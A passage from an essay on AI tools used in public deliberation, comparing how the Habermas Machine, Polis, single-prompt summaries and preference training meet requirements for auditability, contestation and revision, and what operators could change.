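The Habermas Machine has a proper count, but it doesn't fully meet any of the four requirements, because participants can't see the rankings that a model predicts for them and uses as their votes. A single-prompt summary could even be easier to audit. If a council published the responses, the prompt and the random seed, and used a downloadable model with deterministic software, outsiders could rerun the whole procedure. They couldn't do that with a simulated election whose predicted rankings are secret. P5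 still wouldn't learn from the rerun why the weekend trial lost.

The choice of voting rule may matter less than having a record of votes. When Low and colleagues replaced the Schulze method with a Bradley-Terry count of the same agents' rankings, language models judged the winning statements to be nearly as representative.

### What operators could change

Several systems could meet more of the four requirements without being redesigned. An operator of the Habermas Machine could let participants correct their predicted rankings. A government department could send respondents the labels its tool gave their responses and have someone review their objections. Anthropic could have given a reason for rejecting each of the public's rules that it left out.

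Operators can also meet fewer of the requirements than their system allows. A council that uses Polis can keep the votes secret and reject statements without giving reasons, even though the software is open-source.

Openness alone would help less with single-prompt summaries, which have no count to publish, and with preference training, where tracing one rater's effect would still take a great deal of computation.

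Operators could pass the test for revision with any of these designs. X could commit to answering every proposed change to its scoring code, and a council that uses Polis could let a panel of residents set the rules for moderators. Both would have to give up some control, which may explain why no company or government in the table has taken such a step.
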